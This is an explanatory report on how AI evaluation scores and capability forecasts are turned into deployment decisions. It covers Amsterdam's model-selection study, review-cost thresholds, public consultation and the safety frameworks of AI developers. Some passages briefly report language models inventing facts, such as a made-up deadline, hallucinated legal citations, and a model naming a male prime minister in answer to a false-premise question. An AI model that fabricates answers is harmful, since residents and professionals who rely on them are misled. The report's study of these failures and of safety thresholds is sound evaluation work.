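# Turning AI evaluation results and capability forecasts into deployment decisions

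## What is translated, by whom, and into which decisions

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) models consider both test results and forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do later when they decide whether to deploy a model. The testers and forecasters who produce this evidence work in AI companies, universities, government institutes and specialist firms, and they are often not the people who act on it. Executives, product managers and public officials have to turn a percentage or a probability into a decision, and much of its meaning can be lost in the process.

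Suppose a city official must decide whether a language model may answer residents' letters, and knows only that the model scored 88% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), a study for the City of Amsterdam, uses almost the same example. It points out that the official cannot tell what the score measures or whether it is good, let alone what it implies for real letters.

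The model may have scored 88% without writing anything. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) explains that testers often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, with no text generated. A reply to a resident is free text that has to apply the city's own rules, in Dutch, to one household's facts, in language the resident can follow. The total also doesn't show which 12% the model got wrong, so it is unclear whether the mistakes were about law, which might matter here, or about subjects such as astronomy, which hardly would. A score of 88% also doesn't set a model apart, since El Filali and Bedar consider the test effectively solved by frontier models, the most capable of their day.

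All the information about the city is missing too. The official would want to know who checks a draft before it goes out, how a wrong deadline harms a resident who relies on it, and how often the staff who currently write the letters make the same mistake.

### Terms and options

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do (its capability) or tends to do (its propensity). The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes these tests from the analysis that follows, in which experts work out what the results imply for risk. Ideally, testers measure capability after trying hard to bring out the model's best performance. A capability test might check whether a model can state the deadline for objecting to a parking fine. A propensity test might check whether a model that doesn't know the deadline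 admits it or invents one, as even a knowledgeable model may do.

A capability forecast is a probabilistic statement about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. For example, a forecast might give a 30% chance that, by the end of next year, some model on the market will answer objection letters with fewer errors than the city's staff.

A developer is an organisation that trains a model and decides whether and how to make it available. A deployer uses a model in its own work or product. The city is a deployer, and an AI company that builds its own model into its own product is both a developer and a deployer.

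Developers have more choices than releasing a model or not:

- They can withhold the model altogether.
- They can keep it internal, for their own staff. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about these decisions than about public releases.
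- They can give limited access, for instance to trusted partners or to red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.
- They can release it as a hosted service with safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, which they can tighten later.
- They can release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can then run and modify it, and the developer cannot call the copies back.

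How far a developer can reverse each choice matters as much as how many people the choice reaches. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer who can change a deployment quickly can gather safety evidence while still being able to intervene. This helps mainly with harms that build up gradually and does little against sudden, severe harm that comes without warning.

Deployers can decline a model, use it with varying degrees of human review, or let it act alone within limits. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a hypothetical Ontario law firm that can refuse the assistant, accept only search suggestions from it, let it draft memos that lawyers check line by line, or let it draft with a lighter check. The firm compares these policies on the defects left in the final memo, the lawyers' time and the exposure of confidential material, among other things.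 The city could also combine options: let the model answer questions on its own about opening hours, have it draft permit letters for a civil servant to check, and keep it away from objections to fines. An MMLU score cannot help the official choose among these arrangements because it is the same under all of them.

### From score to action

Getting from a test result to a decision takes several inferences, and a different person may make each one. The table shows these inferences for the letters case. The division of labour varies in practice. In Amsterdam, for example, engineers, product owners or policymakers may help choose a model, depending on the project.

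| Step | In the letters case | Who usually does it | What can go missing at the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | The model picks the right option on 88% of questions | Evaluator | Which questions it got wrong, and under what test conditions |
| Claim about ability | "The model has broad, reliable knowledge" | Evaluator or developer | The difference between exam questions and letters |
| Scenario | A reply gives the wrong deadline and a resident loses the right to object | Risk analyst, with the product owner | Details of how staff and residents really behave |
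| Likelihood and size of harm or benefit | Wrong deadlines per month, cost to each resident, staff hours saved | Forecaster and risk analyst | The width of the uncertainty, and the assumptions behind the estimate |
| Comparison with a criterion | No more wrong deadlines than staff produce now | Product owner | Who chose the criterion, and why |
| Action | Approval for permit letters only, with human review | Executive | The conditions attached to the approval |
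| Revision | Staff report errors, or the supplier changes the model, and the city reconsiders | Users and product owner | Errors that residents never notice or report |

The criterion may be a limit on the model's ability (a capability threshold) or on expected harm (a risk threshold).

Reynolds's central claim is that two inferences may each be well supported without supporting the conclusion drawn from combining them. To check whether two studies can be linked, Reynolds describes what each observed under five headings: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period covered. If the end of one study differs from the start of the next under any heading, more evidence is needed to connect them.

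All five change between the MMLU score and the city's letters. The test was run on a bare model, whereas the city would use a model with its own instructions, a database of local rules and a civil servant at the end of the process. The model would handle residents' letters in an office routine instead of exam questions in a test set-up. The relevant outcome is an error in a posted letter. The period is the coming year, during which the supplier may well update the model.

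Reynolds uses a hypothetical legal example to show how large the resulting error can be. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the testers supply the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a retrieval tool, a program that looks up sources before it writes. Both findings are sound, but neither study tested for omissions. If the tool misses a decisive court ruling on 20% of requests, and nobody has told the lawyers to search for missing rulings, one memo in five goes out with a serious defect.

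The percentages are hypothetical, so they don't show how common such breaks are, but Reynolds points to a similar real case. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or invented content), arguing that the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues then tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in a preregistered evaluation, published in 2025, and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for each product.

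A chain can also fail when the two studies do match. Let B be a model's benchmark score, D the state of a draft (sound or faulty) and Z the state of the letter after review. The probability of a faulty letter, given the score, is

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D = d, B)\, P(D = d \mid B).$$

For each possible state of the draft, the formula multiplies the probability of that state at the given score by the probability that the final letter is faulty, then adds up the results. A typical study of reviewers supplies only P(Z | D), the chance that a fault survives review, averaged over all the models in the study. The formula needs the chance for models with the given score, which can differ from the average. In an invented example, 5% of a high-scoring model's drafts contain a fault and reviewers catch 90% of faults on average, so the predicted rate of faulty letters is 0.5%. But a strong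 model may fail mostly by leaving things out, which gives a reviewer nothing on the page to notice. If reviewers catch only 40% of its faults, the true rate is 3%, six times the prediction.

Evaluation results can lose necessary detail through averaging before they are first handed over. Reynolds cites a dataset from Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and scored models with and without it. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median net change in score was under one percentage point, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. In the median pairing, scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. A deployer who receives only the overall score cannot tell whether the losses fell on the questions most like its own work.

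In educational testing, a long-standing view holds that validity belongs to a particular use of a score and not to the test itself, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this view to machine learning. Reynolds grants that the older theory can account for all of these problems. The new element in AI is that separate parties produce the studies for separate purposes, and somebody later assembles them into an argument. No single party sees the whole chain. The developer knows the exact model version, the test prompts and the results for each question, but only the deployer can sample its own cases and watch its own reviewers.

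Instead of relying on MMLU, the city can run a sample of past letters through the complete system, with the usual review, and count the errors in the finished replies. Such a study replaces the inference from MMLU without confirming it, so the score is useful at most for drawing up a shortlist. The study is usually better evidence for a bounded use, though its results hold only for the configuration tested and the kinds of letter sampled. A developer deciding on a general release cannot fully replicate this approach because it cannot sample the work of every future customer, so the claims it can support are narrower.

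### Predicting well and helping someone choose

Weather forecasters faced the same difficulty decades ago. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes a forecast's consistency with the forecaster's own judgement, its quality (how well it matches what happens) and its value (how much users benefit by acting on it). A high-quality forecast can have no value. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) gives the example of a flood forecast close to the usual flood risk, from which a farmer who already knew that risk may learn little. The paper proposes judging forecasts by whether farmers change their decisions. Such changes show usefulness more readily than one season's results, which depend too much on that season's weather, provided that researchers can identify all the decisions the forecast affects.

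A further complication with AI forecasts is that the decision may alter the thing forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, observes that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would shift that chance. It recommends conditional forecasts, such as how the odds change under different investments or policies. The criticism is fair for anyone trying to prevent or hasten an event, but it has less force for someone who only wants to be ready. Farmers can benefit from a monsoon forecast even though they cannot change the monsoon, and a city choosing between a one-year and a five-year software contract is in much the same position.

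Even a perfect conditional forecast does not determine the decision. Sarma and colleagues point out that two people who accept the same numbers can decide differently because they differ in aims, available options and tolerance for risk. Wilks argues for using probabilities in weather forecasts for this reason, since they keep the forecaster's job separate from the user's. If a tester reports that 3% of letters contain an error, the official can judge whether that rate is tolerable. A tester who instead reports that the model is "accurate enough" has already made that judgement, probably without knowing how an error would affect a resident.

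According to the Frontier Model Forum, some AI developers similarly separate the people who assess a model from those who make decisions about it, so that project pressure does not bear directly on the assessment. However, detail can be lost whenever assessors hand their findings to decision-makers. The separation also cannot leave all value judgments to the decision-makers, because someone has to choose which errors to count before testing starts.

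### The place of the chain in risk management

Most of these steps have a counterpart in ordinary risk management, of the kind that makers of medical devices practise. Ziosi and colleagues, following international standards, divide it into five stages:

1. Planning fixes the scope, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk.
2. Identification lists the sources of risk and the events that could follow from them.
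3. Analysis estimates how likely and how severe the consequences are.
4. Risk evaluation compares those estimates with the criteria.
5. Mitigation reduces any risk that fails the comparison, and the assessment then starts again.

Release follows only when the risk is acceptable. Monitoring and review run alongside all five stages.

AI testers use "evaluation" to mean a test, which belongs to the analysis stage, while risk managers use it to mean comparing the risk with the criteria. A risk manager who hears that "the evaluation is complete" may therefore conclude that somebody has judged the risk acceptable, when a colleague has only produced a score. Ziosi and colleagues caution that test results alone cannot express risk, because risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity and a score contains neither. For deliberate misuse, the Frontier Model Forum suggests starting from uplift,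 meaning how much more a person achieves with a model than without it. An analyst would combine this with the number of potential attackers, how likely they are to try and how likely they are to succeed in real conditions. The Forum adds that there is no agreed method for making such estimates.

Under the standards, the stages also run in a different order from the table. The official in the example starts with a score and works towards a decision because the information arrives in that order. A city following the standards would write down which letters it has in mind, what could go wrong with them and how much error it would accept before looking for a test.

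The standards differ on whether benefits count. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards, covers only harm, and Ziosi and colleagues give it priority because their subject is safety. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, for better or worse. A developer asking whether its model could help someone build a weapon has good reason to use the narrower definition. The city official needs the broader one, because if the city declines the model, residents will keep waiting as long for replies as they do now.

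## Setting requirements with users and affected people

A city that writes down its criteria before looking for a test can draw them from its staff and residents. Staff who draft letters know which mistakes a tired colleague is likely to miss, and residents know how a wrong deadline can harm them, but people rarely state such things in a form that a tester can measure. A resident may just want to be able to trust the letter. The city could turn that into two requirements: at most one reply in 500 gives a wrong deadline, and the model hands a case to a civil servant when the rules don't settle it. A tester can check both against past letters.

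Organisations can gather these wishes through questionnaires, interviews or group discussions. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on measuring the real-world effects of AI, contrasts such consultation with co-creation, in which outsiders work with the designers from the first description of the setting to monitoring the finished system. Street Review, a project described in *The urban right to AI* (2026), partly follows the co-creation approach. Residents help produce the criteria and labels for judging public spaces, and the project treats these as documents for holding a city to account as well as material for training a model.

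### How Amsterdam set its requirements

Samson and colleagues began their study for the City of Amsterdam with an advisory board of nine city employees. The board included AI project managers, policymakers, team leads who put AI systems into production, a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer. In March 2025 the researchers sent the board a questionnaire. They first asked which values matter most when a government uses a language model, without suggesting answers. They then asked members to rate ten values from 1 to 5. Five concerned the model's output (quality, factuality, safety, inclusion and political preference), and two concerned its knowledge of Dutch culture and of the city's own data. The other three were cost, sustainability and openness about training data.

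Seven of the nine members replied. Six gave the top score to inclusion and five gave it to factuality. Cost averaged 3.7, and knowledge of Dutch culture and of the city's own data ranked last.

Honesty was not on the list of values, but it came up when the board met to write down what each one meant in practice. While discussing factuality, members said they could accept a model that fails to answer, as long as it is open about its limits. The researchers therefore made honesty a separate requirement. A questionnaire alone might well have missed it, because a member who rates factuality 5 doesn't get to explain what they mean by the word. The same discussion narrowed inclusion to mean that a model should respond consistently whatever the user's gender, religion, origin or other protected characteristics.

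The researchers also interviewed 18 people across the city, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers. Some teams wanted more political guidance when choosing a model for sensitive projects. Even technical staff struggled to make sense of benchmark scores. They said raw scores would tempt them to pick the highest-scoring model over one that works equally well in practice and better fits the city's other values. In response, the researchers converted their quality scores into ratings from 1 to 5.

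Finally, 429 users of the city's internal chatbot for civil servants answered questions similar to the board's. They rated quality and factuality far above everything else, and sustainability and inclusion substantially lower than the board had. Samson and colleagues did not investigate why, but they suggest that people focused on finishing a task may not yet know about the wider risks. Another possible reason is that civil servants see the model's factual errors every day but would have to compare many letters to notice unequal treatment. The researchers used the survey mainly to check that they had missed nothing crucial, and they recommend giving users' needs more emphasis next time.

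Based on all this and on what they judged feasible, the researchers chose six dimensions: energy consumption, social bias, factuality, honesty, training data transparency and cost. They describe energy and bias as the joint top priorities, with factuality third. In the questionnaire, however, inclusion and factuality ranked highest, and the paper doesn't explain how energy moved up. Safety, one of the ten original values, is not among the six.

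The researchers then tested 31 models on these dimensions and on two everyday tasks, simplifying and summarising text. Their measurements did not capture everything the board had asked for.

| What the board wanted | What the researchers measured | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Low energy use | Electricity per thousand prompts | Commercial models such as GPT-5, whose providers disclose too little |
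| Equal treatment | Stereotyped answers about age and disability, and simulated hiring decisions by gender and origin | Religion, which the board had mentioned, and most of the city's sixteen protected grounds |
| Factuality | Estimated accuracy on three machine-translated question sets | The city's own rules |
| Honesty | Share of 530 Dutch prompts on which the model admits a limitation | Whether it also declines questions it could answer |
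| Openness about training data | A label: open, described or closed | Whether the developer obtained the data ethically |
| Reasonable cost | Price per thousand prompts | Staff time spent checking the output |

The honesty test is the most original of these, since no Dutch version existed. Its prompts call for the model to admit something, such as that the question rests on a false premise or lacks necessary information. One prompt asks who the first female prime minister of the Netherlands was, although the country had not had one. One model answered Dries van Agt, a man, and only later said that there had been no female prime minister. The study counts this as dishonest. That seems the right rule for a city, because a resident may stop reading after the first sentence.

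No residents sat on the board, gave interviews or answered the survey. The requirements therefore reflect the views of people who would choose, manage or use the model, and only indirectly those of the people who would receive its letters. Residents might have asked for something else, such as a named person to call when a letter seems wrong.

### Weights and minimum requirements

Suppose the official choosing a model for residents' letters has narrowed the choice to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Mistral Small 24B, from the French developer Mistral AI. Both are older models, used here to illustrate the method. The table uses Samson and colleagues' published ratings, with the raw scores (from 0 to 1) in brackets.

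| | GPT-5 | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4 (0.76) | 3 (0.70) |
| Honesty | 1 (0.14) | 3 (0.41) |
| Total with equal weights | 5 | 6 |
| Total with factuality weighted three to one | 13 | 12 |
| Minimum rating of 3 for honesty | Excluded | Passes |

Mistral wins with equal weights, GPT-5 wins if factuality counts three times as much, and a minimum for honesty removes GPT-5 whatever the weights. To find where the ranking changes, let *w* be the weight on factuality and give honesty a weight of 1. GPT-5 leads when

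$$4w + 1 > 3w + 3, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 2.$$

The official can now ask the board a concrete question: is factuality more than twice as important as honesty? Unfortunately, the answer depends on the scale. With the raw scores, GPT-5 leads only when

$$0.76w + 0.14 > 0.70w + 0.41, \quad \text{that is, when } w > 4.5.$$

At three to one, Mistral would therefore win on the raw scores and lose on the ratings, because a small difference in score can cross a boundary between two rating levels. Mistral Small's factuality score of 0.70 earns a 3, while a larger Mistral model's 0.71 earns a 4. Samson and colleagues say that a difference of one percentage point in accuracy rarely matters to a government's decision, yet here it can change the winner. The ratings help people who can't interpret raw scores, but anyone who adds up ratings should also check how close each score is to a boundary.

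In a weighted total, a high rating on one requirement can offset a low rating on another. This is reasonable for cost and writing style, since a city may be willing to pay a little more for clearer letters. It is harder to defend for honesty. A resident who misses a deadline because the model made up the date gains nothing from the correct answers other residents received. With a minimum requirement, high ratings elsewhere cannot make up for a rating below the minimum, and a board can agree on a minimum without agreeing on exact weights.

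A group that adds minimum requirements one at a time may not notice that it has ruled out every option, because each requirement seems modest on its own. A minimum of 3 for honesty leaves four of the 31 models. If the city also requires a 4 for factuality, only GPT-4o remains, an older OpenAI model that costs about ten times as much per prompt as Mistral Small. If the city then requires measured energy use, no model qualifies.

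A minimum rating can also sound stricter than it is. Mistral Small's honesty rating of 3 out of 5 means that it admitted its limits on 41% of the test prompts. On prompts that call for specialist expertise, it did so only 1% of the time. An official who considers a 3 adequate could approve a model that almost never admits that a question needs an expert. The city would do better to set a maximum error rate for real letters, such as the break-even rate, at which using the model is worth the same with or without human review.

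The two methods work best together. The city can set minimums for the few failures that no benefit should offset, compare the remaining models by weighted score, and check whether the top model changes under other weights that members consider reasonable. If it does, the choice depends on a disagreement about values, which more testing may not resolve.

### Settling a conflict between groups

Amsterdam's board cared much more about inclusion than the chatbot users did. If the city pooled their answers, the users would outvote the board members who replied by about sixty to one. Pooling the answers and letting the board decide would both be poor ways to settle this question, because many of the residents whom a biased letter would harm belong to neither group.

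It helps to put each question to the people who can answer it. Staff can best judge whether a draft saves them time, and residents can say how badly a wrong deadline or an incomprehensible letter affects them. Legal duties, such as equal treatment, apply whatever staff or residents prefer. Where a conflict over values remains, someone whom residents can hold responsible should decide, such as the elected council or an official who answers to it. This would also give the interviewees the political guidance they wanted. Testers should not settle these conflicts by default when they choose what to measure.

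*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies voting theory to AI development and offers a way to organise the input. For each decision, the organisers specify the options, the kind of preference people express and the form of the result. The first decision is whether to authorise the use at all. For permit letters, the city could ask residents to rank three options (no model, a model with human review, a model acting alone) and give the council the combined ranking. This is more useful than asking whether residents "support AI", because each option is an action the city can take.

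When a model could harm people who never chose to use it, its developer and customers cannot claim to speak for everyone at risk. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate statements about who should set thresholds, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts opposed leaving the task to AI companies alone (−1.43) and, more mildly, to governments alone (−0.42). They favoured panels that include affected people (1.08). As sources of input, they rated academic institutions highest (1.43), followed by the people most affected (1.04) and the general public (0.66).

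*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says that regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable, through democratic processes. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Until AI has an equivalent, the *Framework* recommends that developers consult the public. Developers who set no explicit limit on risk still set one implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and outsiders can hardly tell what it is.

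### Public input at AI developers

Developers have asked the public more about how models should behave than about how much risk is acceptable. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for training a model on principles gathered from the public. Participants in this project, which involved the developer Anthropic, proposed principles and voted on them, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers several such experiments. The resulting model, which was an experiment rather than a product, showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles.

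OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a larger effort to connect public views to the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time and differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

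The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it appears, because participants never read the Spec. They agreed with one model's interpretation of it. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation, which could bring the model's rankings closer to people's for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements found in the exercise into proposed changes to the Spec. It adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its internal reviewers made these choices, and they were less likely to adopt a proposal if it changed a rule higher in the Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI did not check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

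Developers appear to have done much less to consult people on acceptable risk. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had members of the public rank AI risks for OpenAI. The participants worried about overreliance and misuse and called for regulation, according to *Positive Alignment* (2026). A ranking shows which risks worry people most, but not how much of each risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated a framework organised into "Tracked Categories", OpenAI's term, at 0% for consulting the public or regulators on acceptable risk.

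*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians on how much risk from AI they would accept. It found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life.

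These answers show strong caution, but they are hard to turn into a limit that a developer could test against. Aviation safety can be stated as deaths per flight, but a general-purpose model has no obvious equivalent of a flight. The 4,000-fold gap in the title depends on highly uncertain forecasts of catastrophe. Noetel uses the results to argue for mandatory testing and independent audits, but names no developer or regulator that has based a limit on them.

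### Objections to participation

Critics often object that participants don't represent the public. Schuett and colleagues also ran a consultation that was open to everyone, but they advertised it on a policy website, by email and on LinkedIn. The 45 participants recommended 79 publications and other resources, which typical members of the public would be unlikely to do. OpenAI's participants had to read English, which excluded many of the people who use its models.

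The importance of a representative sample depends on the purpose. A claim that 80% of Australians would accept a delay needs one. A city that wants to discover what could go wrong needs people with relevant experience, and nine colleagues were enough to identify honesty as a requirement. But leaving out a group can mean missing a requirement, so the city should seek out residents who read little Dutch, even if they are a small share of the population. Better sampling also doesn't protect minorities from being outvoted. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that under Collective Constitutional AI, the principles most participants chose would govern the model even for users who had rejected them.

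Another common objection is that the public lacks technical knowledge, and some participants in Schuett and colleagues' study said the same of affected people. The evidence partly supports this. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States using scenarios based on real incidents. Respondents identified a wide range of risks in particular situations but could be unaware of harmful ways in which companies develop the systems. This suggests asking residents about consequences and leaving the design of the tests to specialists. But *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites research in which people who knew more about AI tended to underestimate its risks.

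The objection is strongest for questions about small probabilities of catastrophe, on which opinions can shift quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of the risk from unimpeded development rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it, and people least familiar with the subject changed their estimates most. They may well have learned something, but a different speaker might have lowered their estimates. Before using such answers to help set a limit, organisers should give participants time and material from several sides, and check whether the answers last.

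The hardest objection to answer is that organisations consult people and then ignore them. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents on a tool that helps Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen reports of child maltreatment. The county presented its four-year process as a model of responsible governance, but the "external stakeholders" named in its evaluation were largely professionals, including the agency's own staff and managers, service providers and a family court judge. Other researchers had worked with affected families and published their concerns in 2019. The official documents don't record these concerns as input to the design, even as input the county considered and rejected. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds clear evidence that AI developers have experimented with public input, but little sign of meaningful adoption.

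Publicly funded models might give participants a firmer role. *Living constitutions* (2026), which uses Denmark as its example, proposes that public programmes repeatedly draft, test, criticise and revise their models' principles with public participation. It argues that these programmes have a democratic legitimacy that commercial developers can't claim. This is still a proposal, and a public body can also ignore people, as Allegheny County seems to have done, judging by its records.

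Organisers can make participants harder to ignore by announcing beforehand which decision their input can change, and by publishing afterwards what happened to each proposal and why. OpenAI did part of this when it released its dataset and described changes it had not adopted. Participants should also stay involved after the first round, as Amsterdam's board did when it commented on intermediate work and checked the results before publication. Ideally, they would see the final requirements before testing begins. For the letters, organisers would show residents the proposed limit on wrong deadlines and ask whether it matches what they meant by a letter they can trust.

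## Setting options and thresholds before the results arrive

People who have waited months for a new system tend to find its test results good enough once they see them. The city can guard against this by writing down, before any test starts, which options it is considering and what result would lead it to choose each one. For ordinary letters, it might consider sending the model's replies unreviewed, having a civil servant review them first, or not using the model.

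### Deriving thresholds from costs

Suppose, using invented figures, that each reply the model drafts saves the city 4 euros in staff time. A wrong reply that reaches a resident costs 200 euros, including the resident's loss and the work of correcting the mistake. A review costs 1.50 euros and catches 80% of errors.

Let *p* be the share of drafts that contain an error. If the city sends drafts out unreviewed, its average gain per reply, in euros, is

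$$4 - 200p.$$

With review, the city pays the 1.50 euros and only a fifth of the errors reach a resident, so the gain is

$$4 - 1.5 - 0.2 \times 200p = 2.5 - 40p.$$

The two gains are equal when 1.5 = 160*p*, at an error rate of about 0.94%. Below that rate, review costs more than the errors it prevents. Above it, review is worth its cost until the error rate reaches 6.25%, where the gain falls to zero. At higher error rates, the city does better without the model.

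| Error rate in drafts | Gain without review (euros) | Gain with review (euros) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.00 | 2.30 | Send unreviewed |
| 2% | 0.00 | 1.70 | Review |
| 5% | −6.00 | 0.50 | Review |
| 8% | −12.00 | −0.70 | Don't use the model |

More generally, let *s* be the saving per reply, *L* the loss from a wrong one, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the share of errors it catches. Review is the best option when

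$$\frac{c}{rL} < p < \frac{s-c}{(1-r)L}.$$

This range exists only if *c* < *rs*. For the city, *rs* is 3.20 euros, and a review costs 1.50. If reviewers caught only 40% of errors, as they might if the model's errors were mostly omissions, *rs* would drop to 1.60 and the range would shrink to between 1.88% and 2.08%. The city would then have little reason to pay for review, and would mainly be choosing between using the model without review and not using it.

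The calculation leaves out some costs that the city may want to add. If a civil servant has to write a fresh reply whenever a review finds an error, the city loses the 4-euro saving on that letter, and the upper threshold falls to about 5.8%. If staff now get 0.5% of letters wrong, replacing their replies avoids 1 euro of harm per letter, which raises the upper threshold to 8.75%. The break-even rate between review and no review stays at 0.94% in that case, because the city avoids that euro of harm with or without review.

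Suppose the measured error rate is 1.2%, high enough to require review. A product owner who has promised faster replies argues that 200 euros was too pessimistic and that a wrong reply really costs about 150. That raises the break-even rate to 1.25%, so the letters can go out unreviewed. Both estimates may be reasonable, but the product owner would be unlikely to have questioned the first one if the error rate had been 0.8%.

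The city can still correct a figure when it learns something new, such as what complaints cost to handle. It should record the reason and apply the new figure from the next test onwards. Similarly, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to trying not to make a safety goal less ambitious just because the company missed it.

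### Harms that need a limit

In the calculation above, gains of 4 euros from each of fifty good drafts offset the loss from one wrong letter. That is tolerable if the wrong letter only leads to a second phone call. But if it causes a resident to lose the right to object to a fine, gains elsewhere shouldn't offset that harm, just as they shouldn't offset an honesty rating below the minimum.

A fixed limit suits harms that nobody can reverse or properly compensate, harms to people who gain nothing from the system, and breaches of legal duties such as equal treatment. It also suits losses that would destroy the organisation before later gains could offset them. Ziosi and colleagues quote one such limit, the safety goal that "no single failure shall cause loss of life".

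The city's requirements already include one such limit, that at most one posted reply in 500, or 0.2%, gives a wrong deadline. Suppose 0.9% of drafts contain an error and half of these errors are wrong deadlines. On costs alone, the city should send the letters unreviewed, but then 0.45% of them would give a wrong deadline, more than twice the limit. Review would reduce this to 0.09% if reviewers catch wrong deadlines as well as they catch other errors. At this error rate, review lowers the average gain per letter from 2.20 to 2.14 euros, so keeping to the limit costs the city 6 cents a letter. Whoever sets a limit should see this figure, because a limit can be very expensive.

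### Safety margins

A safety margin is the distance kept below a threshold to allow for error in the tests, change in the model or failure of safeguards. Suppose the city's best guess is an error rate of 0.8%, just under the break-even rate, but it sees a one-in-ten chance that the true rate is 3%. The average of these possibilities is

$$0.9 \times 0.8\% + 0.1 \times 3\% = 1.02\%,$$

so review is the better choice. The average is the right figure to use here because both gains change in a straight line with *p*. A city that compared only its best guess with the threshold would send the letters unreviewed and, on average, lose money by it.

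The city could therefore require a tested error rate of, say, 0.5% before it drops review. This also leaves some room for supplier updates and for letters that are harder than those in the test. The margin below the upper threshold should probably be larger, because that threshold depends heavily on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 60% instead of 80%, the threshold falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%.

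### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer worried about biological weapons can't do the city's calculation with any confidence, and people outside the company would bear nearly all of the loss. It could still set a risk threshold, a level of expected harm above which it won't deploy, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills more than a stated number of people. To apply the threshold, it would need a risk model to estimate how the AI's abilities could lead to deaths, and those estimates are often very uncertain.

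Developers therefore rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stated safeguards or limits once a model reaches them. Anthropic sets one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Testers can look for this ability directly, but two models that both have it can carry very different risks if one has strong filters and the other's weights are free to download. Each capability threshold therefore depends on an assumption about how much harm the ability leads to, which the developer may never have written down.

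Thresholds also differ in what happens when a model reaches them. Some stop release or further training, while others let the work continue with added safeguards. In practice, the second kind also stops the work if the safeguards aren't ready. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version of its policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. How often a developer has to stop then depends on how early it starts building safeguards.

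### Three company frameworks

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. As a safety margin, the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework also sets lower alert thresholds for its tests, so that they give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

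| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main areas | Known types of chemical and biological weapon, novel types, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Misuse, AI research, misalignment |
| Response to a threshold | Planned measures, and a wish that the whole industry make a strong argument for safety | Safeguards before deployment at High, and already during development at Critical | A safety case before external release |
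| Fixed safety margin | None | None stated as a distance | Alert thresholds below the critical levels |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

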